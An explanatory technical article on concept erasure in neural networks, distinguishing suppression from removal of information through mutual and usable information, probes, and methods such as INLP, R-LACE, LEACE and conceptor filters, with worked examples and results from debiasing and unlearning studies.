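# How to tell suppression from removal of information in concept erasure tests

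## What is the difference between weakening information and removing it?

Concept erasure techniques edit a neural network, or the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to prevent any later step from reading or using a chosen concept. The concept might be a job applicant's gender, the object in a photograph, or whether a noun is singular or plural. Many of these edits only suppress the information, by weakening it or keeping it from reaching the output, but common tests often give the same result as if it had been removed. To distinguish suppression from removal, we have to define what it means for a list of numbers to hold information.

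### Representations, probes and edits

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called the layer's representation of the input. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, each of which represents every word in a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. None of these numbers has an assigned meaning. Training sets their values, and whatever the network has learned about grammar is encoded somewhere in them.

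Grammatical number is a convenient test case because English requires a verb to agree with its subject. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb "goes" must agree with the singular "boy", even though the plural "keys" comes right before it. When the verb is hidden, BERT passes the test if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used this test on sentences from Wikipedia to find out how BERT encodes number and whether it relies on that encoding.

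The usual instrument is a probe, a separate classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the model's representations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its weak points. A linear probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds a constant and turns the sum into a probability:

p(singular | x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here θ is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

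The weights also define a direction in the 768-dimensional space, which an erasure method can act on. Lasri and colleagues trained a linear probe for grammatical number and set the component of every representation along θ to zero, an operation called projection. They then trained a new probe on the result and repeated the process until no linear probe could predict number.

### Presence, extraction and use

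People often confuse three questions about such an edit: whether number is present in the representation, whether a given kind of reader can extract it, and whether the network uses it. A reader is any procedure that takes the representation and returns a guess about the concept, such as a probe or the network's later layers.

Presence has a classical measure, the mutual information between the representation X and the concept Z:

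I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the representation, and H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. I(X;Z) is then 1 bit if the representation fully determines number, and 0 if it is independent of number. I(X;Z) does not depend on how hard it is to extract the concept from the representation.

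Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This follows if no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, which is close to certain for real-valued vectors, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. So for an unedited network, we know whether the information is present before training a probe. A reversible edit, such as halving every number in the vectors, also leaves I(X;Z) unchanged.

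Nobody can compute I(X;Z) directly for a real network, because the true distribution is unknown. A probe gives a lower bound: I(X;Z) is at least H(Z) minus the probe's average log loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability). The gap between this bound and the true value is the probe's shortfall from the best possible predictor, and it can be large enough to mislead. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the remaining uncertainty about Turkish parts of speech was 0.36 bits given BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits given fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word regardless of the sentence. The true values can't be in that order, because BERT's vectors determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The estimates were wrong even though the team trained 50 probes for each one and kept the best. A low reading from a probe is therefore rather weak evidence that little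 information is there.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. Choose a family V of predictors, say all linear probes. H_V(Z|X) is the lowest average log loss that members of V can reach when they see X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest they can reach without it. The difference is the V-information, or usable information:

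I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X)

If the family V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. For example, a message encrypted with a good cipher has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but almost no V-information about them for anyone who can't break the cipher.

Suppose an edited representation consists of two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the noun is plural exactly when the two have the same sign. Multiplying a by b always gives the right answer, so I(X;Z) is 1 bit. The V-information for linear probes is zero, because a and b each have the same average for singulars and plurals, and a linear probe minimizes its log loss by ignoring both and predicting 50%. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally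 that a highly non-linear encoding can combine high total information with low usable information.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when X alone is processed further, as happens in decryption. In the two-number example, a later layer that computes a times b would bring the V-information for linear probes back up to the full bit. Zero V-information for one family of readers therefore does not establish that X and Z are independent, although independence does guarantee zero for every family.

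Xu and colleagues used three datasets common in fairness research to train features that would prevent one family of neural networks from predicting a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. They then tested whether other families could predict the attribute from the same features. Generally, the other families could, although the family used in training could not.

Whether the network *uses* number is a causal question. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a system of equations, one for each internal variable. An intervention replaces some of the equations and leaves the others unchanged; a "hard" intervention fixes the chosen variables at constant values whatever the input. Projection to a constant does the same to a direction spread over many neurons, and the paper includes concept erasure among the methods its theory covers. We can then measure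 use by the edit's effect on the output, for instance how far accuracy in choosing between "goes" and "go" falls.

A linear probe can extract information from a layer even when the model's task no longer depends on it there. Lasri and colleagues found that linear probes eliminate nearly all uncertainty about a noun's grammatical number in every layer of BERT, yet erasing number at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8. After that layer, the information has already moved towards the verb.

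A network can only use information that its later layers can extract. But those layers are non-linear, so they may be able to extract information even when a linear probe does no better than chance.

### What "removed" has to specify

We can use these quantities to define the erasure terms fairly exactly, writing X′ for the edited representation. *Suppression* is an edit that shrinks the concept's signal, or stops it from reaching the output, but leaves some information about the concept in X′, so I(X′;Z) > 0. *Output masking* is suppression in which inner layers still carry the concept but it no longer shows in the output. *Removal* is an edit after which no reader in a named family V can predict the concept from X′, so I_V(X′→Z) = 0. *Complete removal* means I(X′;Z) = 0, so no reader of any kind can predict the concept from X′.

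Terminology varies between papers. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, use "suppression" for output masking and "deletion" when a class has been removed from the representations in all layers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calls zero mutual information "perfect" erasure and uses "relaxed" erasure when some leakage remains. It also notes that perfect erasure alone is easy to achieve, because a function that outputs random vectors erases every concept perfectly but also destroys all other information.

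The same edit can remove information for one decoder and only suppress it for another. The edit that leaves a and b behind removes number for linear probes but only suppresses it for decoders that can multiply a and b. The claim "number has been removed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of decoder.

A claim that information was removed also has to specify the layer and, in a language model, the word position. Information moves between positions through attention, which lets the vector for one word draw on the vectors of others. When Lasri and colleagues cut the hidden verb's direct attention to the noun, agreement accuracy fell by only about 10%. When they cut every word's attention to the noun, it fell by up to about 40%. Most of the information evidently travels through other words, and an edit at the noun's position doesn't affect copies that have already moved to other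 positions.

The data distribution is the easiest condition to forget. Every quantity above is an average over some population of inputs, so an edit can leave no measurable information in the population it was fitted to and still leave some in another. For example, Lasri and colleagues learned one set of directions from verbs and another from nouns. Erasing the verb directions at the noun's position left agreement intact, because BERT encodes number differently for the two. They also say they assume that their Wikipedia sentences represent the agreement task in general.

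One testable claim is that no linear probe can predict the noun's number from layer 5 at the noun's position on sentences from this corpus.

The reason for erasing a concept determines which readers of the representation matter. Interpretability researchers want to learn whether a model relies on the concept, so the relevant reader is the rest of the network. If an edit only weakens the signal and the model's behaviour doesn't change, they may wrongly conclude that the model never used the concept. In fairness work, the readers also include classifiers that haven't been trained yet. A company that shares representations of job applicants, with gender supposedly erased, does not know what classifiers its customers will train on them.

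The need for full removal is strongest in machine unlearning, which tries to take the influence of particular data out of a trained model. The EU's data protection law grants a "right to be forgotten", and developers share models on public platforms, where anyone with the weights can inspect the inner layers. Jang and colleagues object that the standard evaluations measure only outputs, such as accuracy on the data the model should have forgotten. A model that masked its outputs perfectly would pass, even if its inner layers still held the information.

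### Debiased word vectors

The dispute over hiding and removing information began with word embeddings, which are simpler than BERT because each word has one vector that stays the same in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used 300-dimensional vectors that an earlier team had trained on Google News. They computed the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found the single direction that best accounted for those differences, the gender direction g.

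"Hard" debiasing has two steps. For every word that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", it subtracts the vector's component along the gender direction g and rescales the result to length 1. It then adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally far from both. A "soft" variant only shrinks the gender component, to balance reducing bias against preserving the original vectors, and it reduced stereotypes less.

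To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and asked crowd workers whether each was stereotyped. A majority of the workers said yes for 19% of the analogies before hard debiasing and 6% after. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

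The analogy test was not very independent of the edit. The generator ranks word pairs by how nearly parallel the difference between x and y is to the difference between "she" and "he". The edit removes the gender direction g from both x and y and makes "she" and "he" differ only along g, so the score is zero by construction. The paper also describes a subtler "indirect bias" between neutral words, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football". Without a ground truth, it could report only that such examples looked better after the edit.

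In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for this remainder in the hard-debiased vectors and in a second set, GN-GloVe. When training GN-GloVe, Zhao and colleagues had tried to confine gender to a single coordinate that users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and labelled the rest by which way they leaned along the gender direction *before* debiasing. They then tested whether these labels could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

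| Test by Gonen and Goldberg | Hard-debiased: before → after | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grouping of the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters: match with the old lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Correlation of the old lean with the lean of a word's nearest neighbours | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
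| Non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words, tested on 4,000 others | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

The clustering result is perhaps the most informative, because the algorithm (k-means) uses no gender labels. After the edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the edit moved all of them very little and in much the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured an average cosine of 0.08 between occupation words and the gender direction, g. Removing the component along g from a word with that cosine reduces its squared length by 0.64%. Strongly gendered words lose more, but most distances between words hardly change.

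Half of the 4,000 test words were male-leaning and half were female-leaning, so the initial uncertainty about a word's lean was 1 bit. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a bound on information. At the classifier's 88.88% accuracy, it implies that the hard-debiased vectors still held at least about 0.5 bits per word about the original lean. A more accurate classifier could only raise this bound.

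Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods were mostly hiding the bias. That seems right for the words they tested, and in the terms above the edit was suppression. But they ran the clustering and the classifier only on the words that were most biased before the edit, so the results provide little evidence about moderately biased words. The experiments also show that the information is still present and can be extracted, but not whether another model would use it. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a classifier for job applications could pick up the remaining cues, but they did not train one.

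## Why does shrinking a signal leave its information in place?

Gonen and Goldberg found leftover gender information in parts of the word vectors that debiasing had barely changed. Information also survives along the direction an edit targets whenever the edit shrinks the signal there without reducing it to zero.

### Undoing a partial edit

Take a direction v of length 1, so that v·x is the component of the representation x along v. A partial edit takes away a share λ of that component, the suppression strength:

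x′ = x − λ(v·x)v

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and λ = 1 is full projection. The component along v after the edit is

v·x′ = (1 − λ)(v·x)

and every component at right angles to v stays as it was. Anyone who knows v and λ can therefore reverse the edit:

x = x′ + (λ/(1 − λ))(v·x′)v

The shrinking can be reversed for every λ except 1, where reversing it would mean dividing by zero. At λ = 1, two inputs that differ only along v land on the same point, and no later calculation on that point can tell them apart. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that the projections in INLP (iterative nullspace projection), the train-and-project loop that Lasri and colleagues ran on BERT, also have no inverse.

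A partial edit multiplies the component along the concept direction v by 1 − λ, with 0 < λ < 1. This is invertible, so it leaves mutual information unchanged and can only suppress the concept's information, not remove it. A linear probe can still recover the same scores. If a probe on the unedited representations used the score w(v·x) + b, a new probe trained on the edited ones gets the same score by increasing its weight to w/(1 − λ). That is twice the original weight at λ = 0.5 and 100 times at λ = 0.99. Training finds this weight without being given λ. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that, after any invertible linear map of the features, a probe keeps all its old scores if the inverse map is applied to its weights.

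A common way to steer a language model away from a trait is to subtract one vector c from all its representations at some layer. This changes the representations even less than shrinking does, because they all move by the same amount and the distances between them stay the same. Adding θ·c to a linear probe's constant b restores its original outputs.

The vector does have to be the same for every input. LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) is an erasure method that guarantees no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit the method. EleutherAI, which develops LEACE, also offers a version that uses each input's true label when editing, and warns that this can increase the information available to non-linear classifiers. For example, suppose a feature is 0 or 1 equally often in class A, but in class B it is 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise. Subtracting each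 class's own average leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in class A, and −0.1 and 0.9 in class B. Both averages are now zero, so a linear probe gains nothing from the feature, but each of the four values occurs in only one class and so identifies it with certainty.

Values of λ above 1 push the component along v past zero and reverse its sign. At λ = 2, the component becomes −(v·x), and a newly trained probe performs as well as before with the sign of its weight flipped.

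### A worked example

Suppose two equally common classes, such as singular and plural, have means of +1 and −1 along the direction v, and each is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. Nothing else in the representation carries information about the concept. The best probe classifies each point by the sign of v·x, and it is wrong when a point lies more than two standard deviations from its class mean towards the other class. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the probe's accuracy is 97.7%.

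The edit moves the class averages to ±(1 − λ) and also shrinks the standard deviation, to 0.5(1 − λ). The averages are still two standard deviations from the midpoint, so accuracy is still 97.7%. If noise of standard deviation τ enters after the edit, accuracy becomes

Φ( (1 − λ) / √(0.25(1 − λ)² + τ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With τ = 0 the factor 1 − λ cancels, for any λ below 1. With τ = 0.5 it doesn't. The last column of the table replaces the noise with rounding to the nearest 0.1.

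| λ | Class averages | Weight a fresh probe needs | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise of 0.5 after the edit | Accuracy, rounded to 0.1 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 1× | 97.7% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | 2× | 97.7% | 81.4% | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | ±0.1 | 10× | 97.7% | 57.9% | 92.0% |
| 0.99 | ±0.01 | 100× | 97.7% | 50.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | none works | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without noise or rounding, shrinking a signal by 99% does not reduce the accuracy of a newly trained probe. Its accuracy falls to chance only when the signal is removed completely.

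A frozen probe, trained before the edit and applied unchanged afterwards, can score high or low while the information stays in place. In this example its threshold is at 0, which still separates the shrunken classes, so its accuracy stays at 97.7% for every λ below 1 and falls to 2.3% at λ = 2. If the same classes were at +3 and +1, with the threshold at 2, halving the signal would move them to 1.5 and 0.5. Nearly every point would then fall below the threshold, and the frozen probe's accuracy would drop to about 51%, while a fresh probe would still get 97.7%.

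The later layers of a network are more like the frozen probe, since their weights don't adjust to the edit. Shrinking a signal can therefore change the output, sometimes abruptly, while all the information is still there. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an experiment that blends the weights of an image generator with those of a copy edited to stop drawing a certain concept. Over most of the blending range, a classifier still recognizes the concept in nearly 100% of the images, but past a threshold that varies by concept, the figure drops abruptly to 0%. Blending weights is a different operation from shrinking one direction, so the algebra doesn't transfer, but a tester who saw only the images on either side of the threshold couldn't tell how little the weights had changed between them.

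### When noise or rounding finishes the job

Noise already in the representation, such as the noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the example, shrinks along with the signal and leaves the odds unchanged. But noise that enters after the edit keeps its full size, so it can destroy the information in the shrunken signal. At λ = 0.99 some information survives, but a tester would need about 16,000 held-out examples before the gap between 50.8% and 50% reached twice its standard error.

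Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, work out the theory with a single neuron that adds random noise to its output. The information it carries about its input is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that one can still tell apart through the noise, so moving the points closer together lowers it directly. They also trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits with noise at every hidden neuron. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 hardly mattered (51 errors, against 50 without noise), whereas noise of 0.5 raised the count to about 2,200. In principle, then, noise too weak to hurt a network could still drown a signal that an edit had already shrunk a hundredfold. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) saw something like this in a small trained network, where a little noise took a flexible probe's AUROC on a weakened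 feature from about 0.72 to about 0.50. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Most networks add no random noise when they run, but they all round their numbers. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that a network with very precise numbers loses almost no information from layer to layer, while one that stores its activations in only a few bits can lose a good deal. Ordinary floating-point numbers fall between these two cases. They keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a small number is as precise as a large one relative to its size. If v lined up with a single coordinate, shrinking the signal along v a hundredfold would lose almost no information. Usually, though, v is spread over hundreds of coordinates that also hold other content. The rounding error then depends on the size of that content, and it can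 erase what remains along v if the remainder is small enough.

Rounding in the measurement can make information look lost when the network still has it. Some researchers estimate mutual information by sorting activations into bins. If the bins are wider than the gap between two clusters, most points fall into one bin and the estimate comes out near zero, as *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) explains. Goldfeld and colleagues traced earlier reports that networks lose information about their inputs during training to this kind of binning. In the noiseless networks those reports studied, the true mutual information is provably either infinite or constant, and the change in the binned estimates came from points of the same class moving closer together.

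Rounding can also leave a trace where an edit was supposed to leave none. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, applied LEACE to the 512 features that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes for pictures from pairs of classes such as cats and dogs. They then trained linear probes to tell the two classes apart:

| Arithmetic used for both edit and probe | Probe trained by gradient descent | Probe solved by formula |
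|---|---|---|
| Single precision (about 7 digits) | about 51% | 83–96% |
| Double precision (about 16 digits) | about 51% | about 51% |
| Coarser formats, including two 16-bit ones | about 51% | about 51% |

In single precision, λ was evidently very slightly different from the intended 1. Sharma and Khattar attribute the high scores to a tiny but consistent remainder, which the formula can amplify because its result doesn't depend on scale. Double precision removes this remainder more accurately. The coarser formats give the same 51%, but this is less reassuring because their rounding scrambles the remainder. The experiment varied the precision of the edit and the probe together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

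### Probes that can't use a large weight

The gradient-trained probe in that experiment missed information that was still present. A probe could in principle recover it with the larger weight w/(1 − λ), but the usual training methods penalize large weights or reach them slowly.

Most testers add an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the data. Producing the same score after the edit then incurs a penalty 1/(1 − λ)² times as large, or 100 times at λ = 0.9 and 10,000 times at λ = 0.99. Jin and colleagues note that applying the same penalty before and after a rescaling does not constrain the probe equally, and in their comparison they mapped the edited features back to the original coordinates before fitting each probe. Scaling each coordinate to the same spread, a routine step, doesn't help much if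 v runs across all of them.

In the worked example, the penalty would not reduce accuracy, since any positive weight on v gives the right sign. But it would push the predicted probabilities towards 50%, and a tester who measured usable information by log loss would find almost none. With hundreds of other directions, accuracy falls as well, because fitting chance patterns in those directions incurs a smaller penalty than fitting the real signal along v.

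Stopping the probe's training early has much the same effect. Plain gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of the signal it multiplies, so shrinking the signal makes each update smaller. The weight must also grow larger to make up for the smaller signal. Together, these increase training time by the same factor of 1/(1 − λ)², so a probe that converged in 100 steps before the edit would need a million at λ = 0.99.

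Limited probe data causes problems through these other limits. A linear probe with no penalty and plenty of examples fits the shrunken data exactly as well as the original. With 100 examples and 768 coordinates, however, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so the tester needs a penalty or a similar rule to choose among them. Such rules generally favour small weights.

One could include these limits in the definition of the family of readers V. If V contains only linear probes with weights below a certain size, a λ close enough to 1 brings the usable information close to zero. Such a V may be a fair model of a later layer with fixed weights, but it is a poor model of an outsider who has the representations and can choose any probe.

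### A soft filter on three language models

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) compared a soft filter of this kind with methods designed for removal. The filter comes from work on recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves at each step. In *Conceptors*, Jaeger (2014) describes how such a network can store several patterns and replay one on demand. A conceptor is a filter fitted to the network's states during one pattern. It lets through the directions in which those states vary most and damps the others. A setting called the aperture controls how much gets through. The filter blocks everything when the aperture is zero and lets everything pass as the aperture grows towards infinity. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors* (2021) traces the name to optics, where a lens's aperture controls how much light reaches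 the film.

In matrix form, with R the covariance matrix of the states, α the aperture and I the identity matrix, the conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

The conceptor C keeps the share c = r/(r + α⁻²) of the signal along a principal direction of R in which the states have variance r. The complement, I − C, suppresses the pattern by multiplying the same direction by 1 − c. This is the partial edit from above, applied along many directions at once, with c as the suppression strength for each. For any finite aperture α, c is below 1, so I − C is invertible. It can become a hard projection only in the limit of infinite aperture, which Jaeger's longer report *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) includes in the formal definition. Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc had already used conceptors against social bias in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022), as a "soft"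 alternative to subtracting the bias directions entirely.

Razdan and Balamurugan tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on seven traits: sycophancy, hallucination, evil, impoliteness, optimism, apathy and humour. For each trait, they used five pairs of instructions, one to bring the trait out and one to prevent it, and asked the model 20 questions under each instruction. They averaged the representations over up to 50 generated tokens, which gave 200 examples per model and trait, half of them with the trait. In each of five rounds, they used 120 examples to fit the edit, 40 to choose and train a fresh L2-penalized probe, and 40 for the final test. No question appeared in more than one of these three groups. The aperture was 0.05.

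| Edit | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .893 | .928 | 0 |
| Soft filter (conceptor complement) | .893 | .928 | 0.09% |
| LEACE, 1 direction | .663 | .730 | 7.9% |
| 1 random direction | .893 | .927 | 2.1% |
| INLP, 20 directions | .669 | .752 | 55.1% |
| 20 random directions | .891 | .927 | 43.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The size of the edit is the squared change it makes to the representations, relative to their natural spread. All figures are averages over the three models and seven traits. The ranking was the same when the groups shared no instructions instead of no questions, with .880 for the soft filter and .651 for LEACE.

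As a control, deleting 20 random directions changed the representations more than five times as much as LEACE did, but the probes performed almost as well as before. So the size of an edit is a bad guide to how much information it removes. LEACE and INLP did reduce what a fresh linear probe could recover, though neither brought its score near .5 on these new questions.

The soft filter behaved as the algebra predicts, but the test was very weak. In the fits to the full data, the filter shrank no direction by more than 17%, and in Llama by no more than 0.2%. It also targets the directions along which examples with the trait differ from each other, which may not be the directions that separate them from the other class. Even a frozen probe might therefore have kept its accuracy.

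Razdan and Balamurugan calculated the filter's effect at apertures up to 2 but ran no probes at those settings. The strongest filter leaves only 0.3% of the signal along its main direction. An unrestricted linear probe could still recover every score. For a penalized probe trained on 40 examples, the penalty on the weight needed to recover the scores would be about 100,000 times as large, so the signal could easily appear erased when it was not.

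The rest of the study concerns what the models wrote. When people use this filter to steer a model, they often multiply the result by a gain β, so that a representation h becomes

m + β(I − C)(h − m)

where m is the average representation of the examples with the trait. The probe tests used β = 1. At the study's steering setting, β = 2, a direction that the filter shrinks to 0.83 of its size ends up at 1.66. In all 21 combinations of model and trait, the complete edit enlarged every direction, which amounts to a negative suppression strength.

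To isolate the filter's effect, Razdan and Balamurugan removed C but kept m and the doubling, then generated 480 pairs of responses that differed only in whether the filter was applied, covering four of the traits. The filter's correction was between 0.09% and 7.8% of the distance that the unfiltered edit moved the representations, but it changed the wording in 285 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and the filter's average effect ranged from −4.75 to +5.25 points across the 12 combinations of model and trait. Every confidence interval included zero, but some are wide enough to hide a real effect, and no human checked the scores. For sycophancy in the smallest model, on a subset of five questions, the filter's effect was +18 points by Gemini's scores and −10 by those of a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same responses.

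## What do methods that promise removal guarantee?

Some erasure methods avoid partial edits by setting part of the representation to exactly zero. They differ in how they choose that part, how much else they destroy, and what anyone can prove about the result. The best-known linear ones are INLP, R-LACE and LEACE, and a representation of two numbers is enough to compare them.

Suppose x₁ averages +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, while x₂ averages 0 for both. Singular and plural nouns are equally common. Within each class, x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5.

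### INLP and R-LACE

In 2020, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced INLP, the method that Lasri and colleagues ran on BERT. It trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction of the classifier's weights θ, and repeats until a new linear classifier does no better than chance.

In the example, the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.5) and an accuracy of 87.6%. It uses x₂, which carries no information about number by itself, to cancel some of the noise in x₁, so θ doesn't point from one class average to the other. After the first projection, the averages still differ along the remaining direction, and a new classifier gets 64.7%. A second round removes that direction too, which erases number along with everything else in the representation.

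Losing two directions matters much less when there are 768 coordinates. But INLP often runs for many rounds, and each round removes a direction. In Razdan and Balamurugan's comparison, 20 rounds changed the representations about seven times as much as LEACE did.

R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues published in 2022, fixes the number of directions in advance and looks for the best ones. It sets up a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P:

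min over θ, max over P, of the classifier's average loss on PX

R-LACE alternates between updating the classifier's weights to lower the loss and updating the projection to raise it. A mixture of two projections is usually not a projection, so during training R-LACE also allows matrices that only shrink some directions. It rounds the final matrix to a true projection because a reader could reverse a partial edit.

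In the example, the best single direction to remove is x₁, which leaves x₂ intact. But gradient training may not find the best projection, so the usual evidence that R-LACE worked is that a classifier failed to predict the concept.

### LEACE and equal class means

LEACE needs no search. It rests on a proof in *LEACE* that these statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. This is the exact meaning of linear guardedness.
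- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with every class label.

A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Log loss and squared error are both convex.

Equal class means imply guardedness because of how averaging affects a linear predictor. If the loss is convex, replacing the predictions for each class with their average can't increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, this average equals its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, the averaged prediction is the same for every input, so no linear predictor beats the best constant guess.

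The converse follows from log loss. If the best constant guess is optimal, then a small change in the weights can't lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. That slope is proportional to the difference between class means. The link to covariance is a single identity, where Zⱼ is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else:

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

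Many linear edits make these covariances zero. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The mean of all representations |
| W | The whitening matrix, (Σ_XX^½)⁺, which gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations |
| Σ_XX | The covariance matrix of the representations |
| Σ_XZ | The covariances between the coordinates and the class labels |
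| P | The orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by WΣ_XZ (a single direction if there are two classes) |
| ⁺ | The pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse wherever the data vary and ignores directions in which they don't |

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, whitens the data, keeps only the part that lines up with the concept, reverses the whitening, and subtracts the result from x.

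In the two-number example, LEACE replaces x₁ with the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂, turning (x₁, x₂) into (0.5x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 1.75, compared with 2 for setting x₁ to zero and 3 for the two rounds of INLP.

Belrose and colleagues tested the methods on BERT's vectors for short biographies, each labelled with a gender and a profession. They tried to recover gender with logistic regression, a linear classifier. LEACE reduced its accuracy to chance with a small edit and R-LACE came close, but INLP didn't. After LEACE, the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier for profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often this classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, so linear guardedness for gender didn't make it treat the two groups equally.

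### When equal means are enough

LEACE removes a concept completely if every class is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. Such classes differ only in their means. A linear edit keeps them normal and changes their covariance matrices in the same way, so once LEACE makes the means equal, the distributions are identical. The edited representation is then independent of the concept, and I(X′;Z) = 0. This happens in the two-number example, where only x₂ is left and it has the same distribution for singular and plural nouns.

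Equal covariance is essential. Suppose that after the edit both classes have mean zero along some direction, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 3. Checking whether the value is more than about 1.57 from zero then identifies the class 74% of the time.

The extreme case is the product example from earlier, in which a and b are independently +1 or −1 and the concept Z is their product (+1 for plural, −1 for singular). The covariance of a with Z is

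E[a · ab] = E[b] = 0

because a² is always 1. The same holds for b. The class means are already equal, so P is zero and LEACE returns every representation unchanged. The concept is linearly guarded, yet a reader that multiplies a by b is right every time.

Even a linear rule can have high accuracy here. "Plural if a + b is greater than 1" is correct for three of the four combinations, or 75% of nouns. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A probe trained with log loss won't find the rule, because predicting 50% for every noun minimizes that loss. The theorem doesn't cover AUROC either, as He, Li and colleagues point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026).

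He and colleagues applied LEACE to the representations that four image models compute for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". On new images, small neural networks recovered the erased attributes with an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the model, while linear attackers reached only 0.538 to 0.554. Equalizing the means therefore left much of the information about these attributes in the representations.

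### From the fitting data to new data

The linear attackers in that experiment would have scored 0.5 if the guarantee extended to new images. LEACE estimates the means and covariances from a sample, so it makes the class means exactly equal only in that sample. A linear probe trained and tested on the same sample scored exactly 0.5 every time, as it must by construction. That test can reveal a rounding problem like the one Sharma and Khattar found, but it provides no evidence about new inputs.

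He and colleagues give a rough upper reference for the AUROC that a linear reader can reach from the remaining difference in means:

Φ( √( (d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)) ) )

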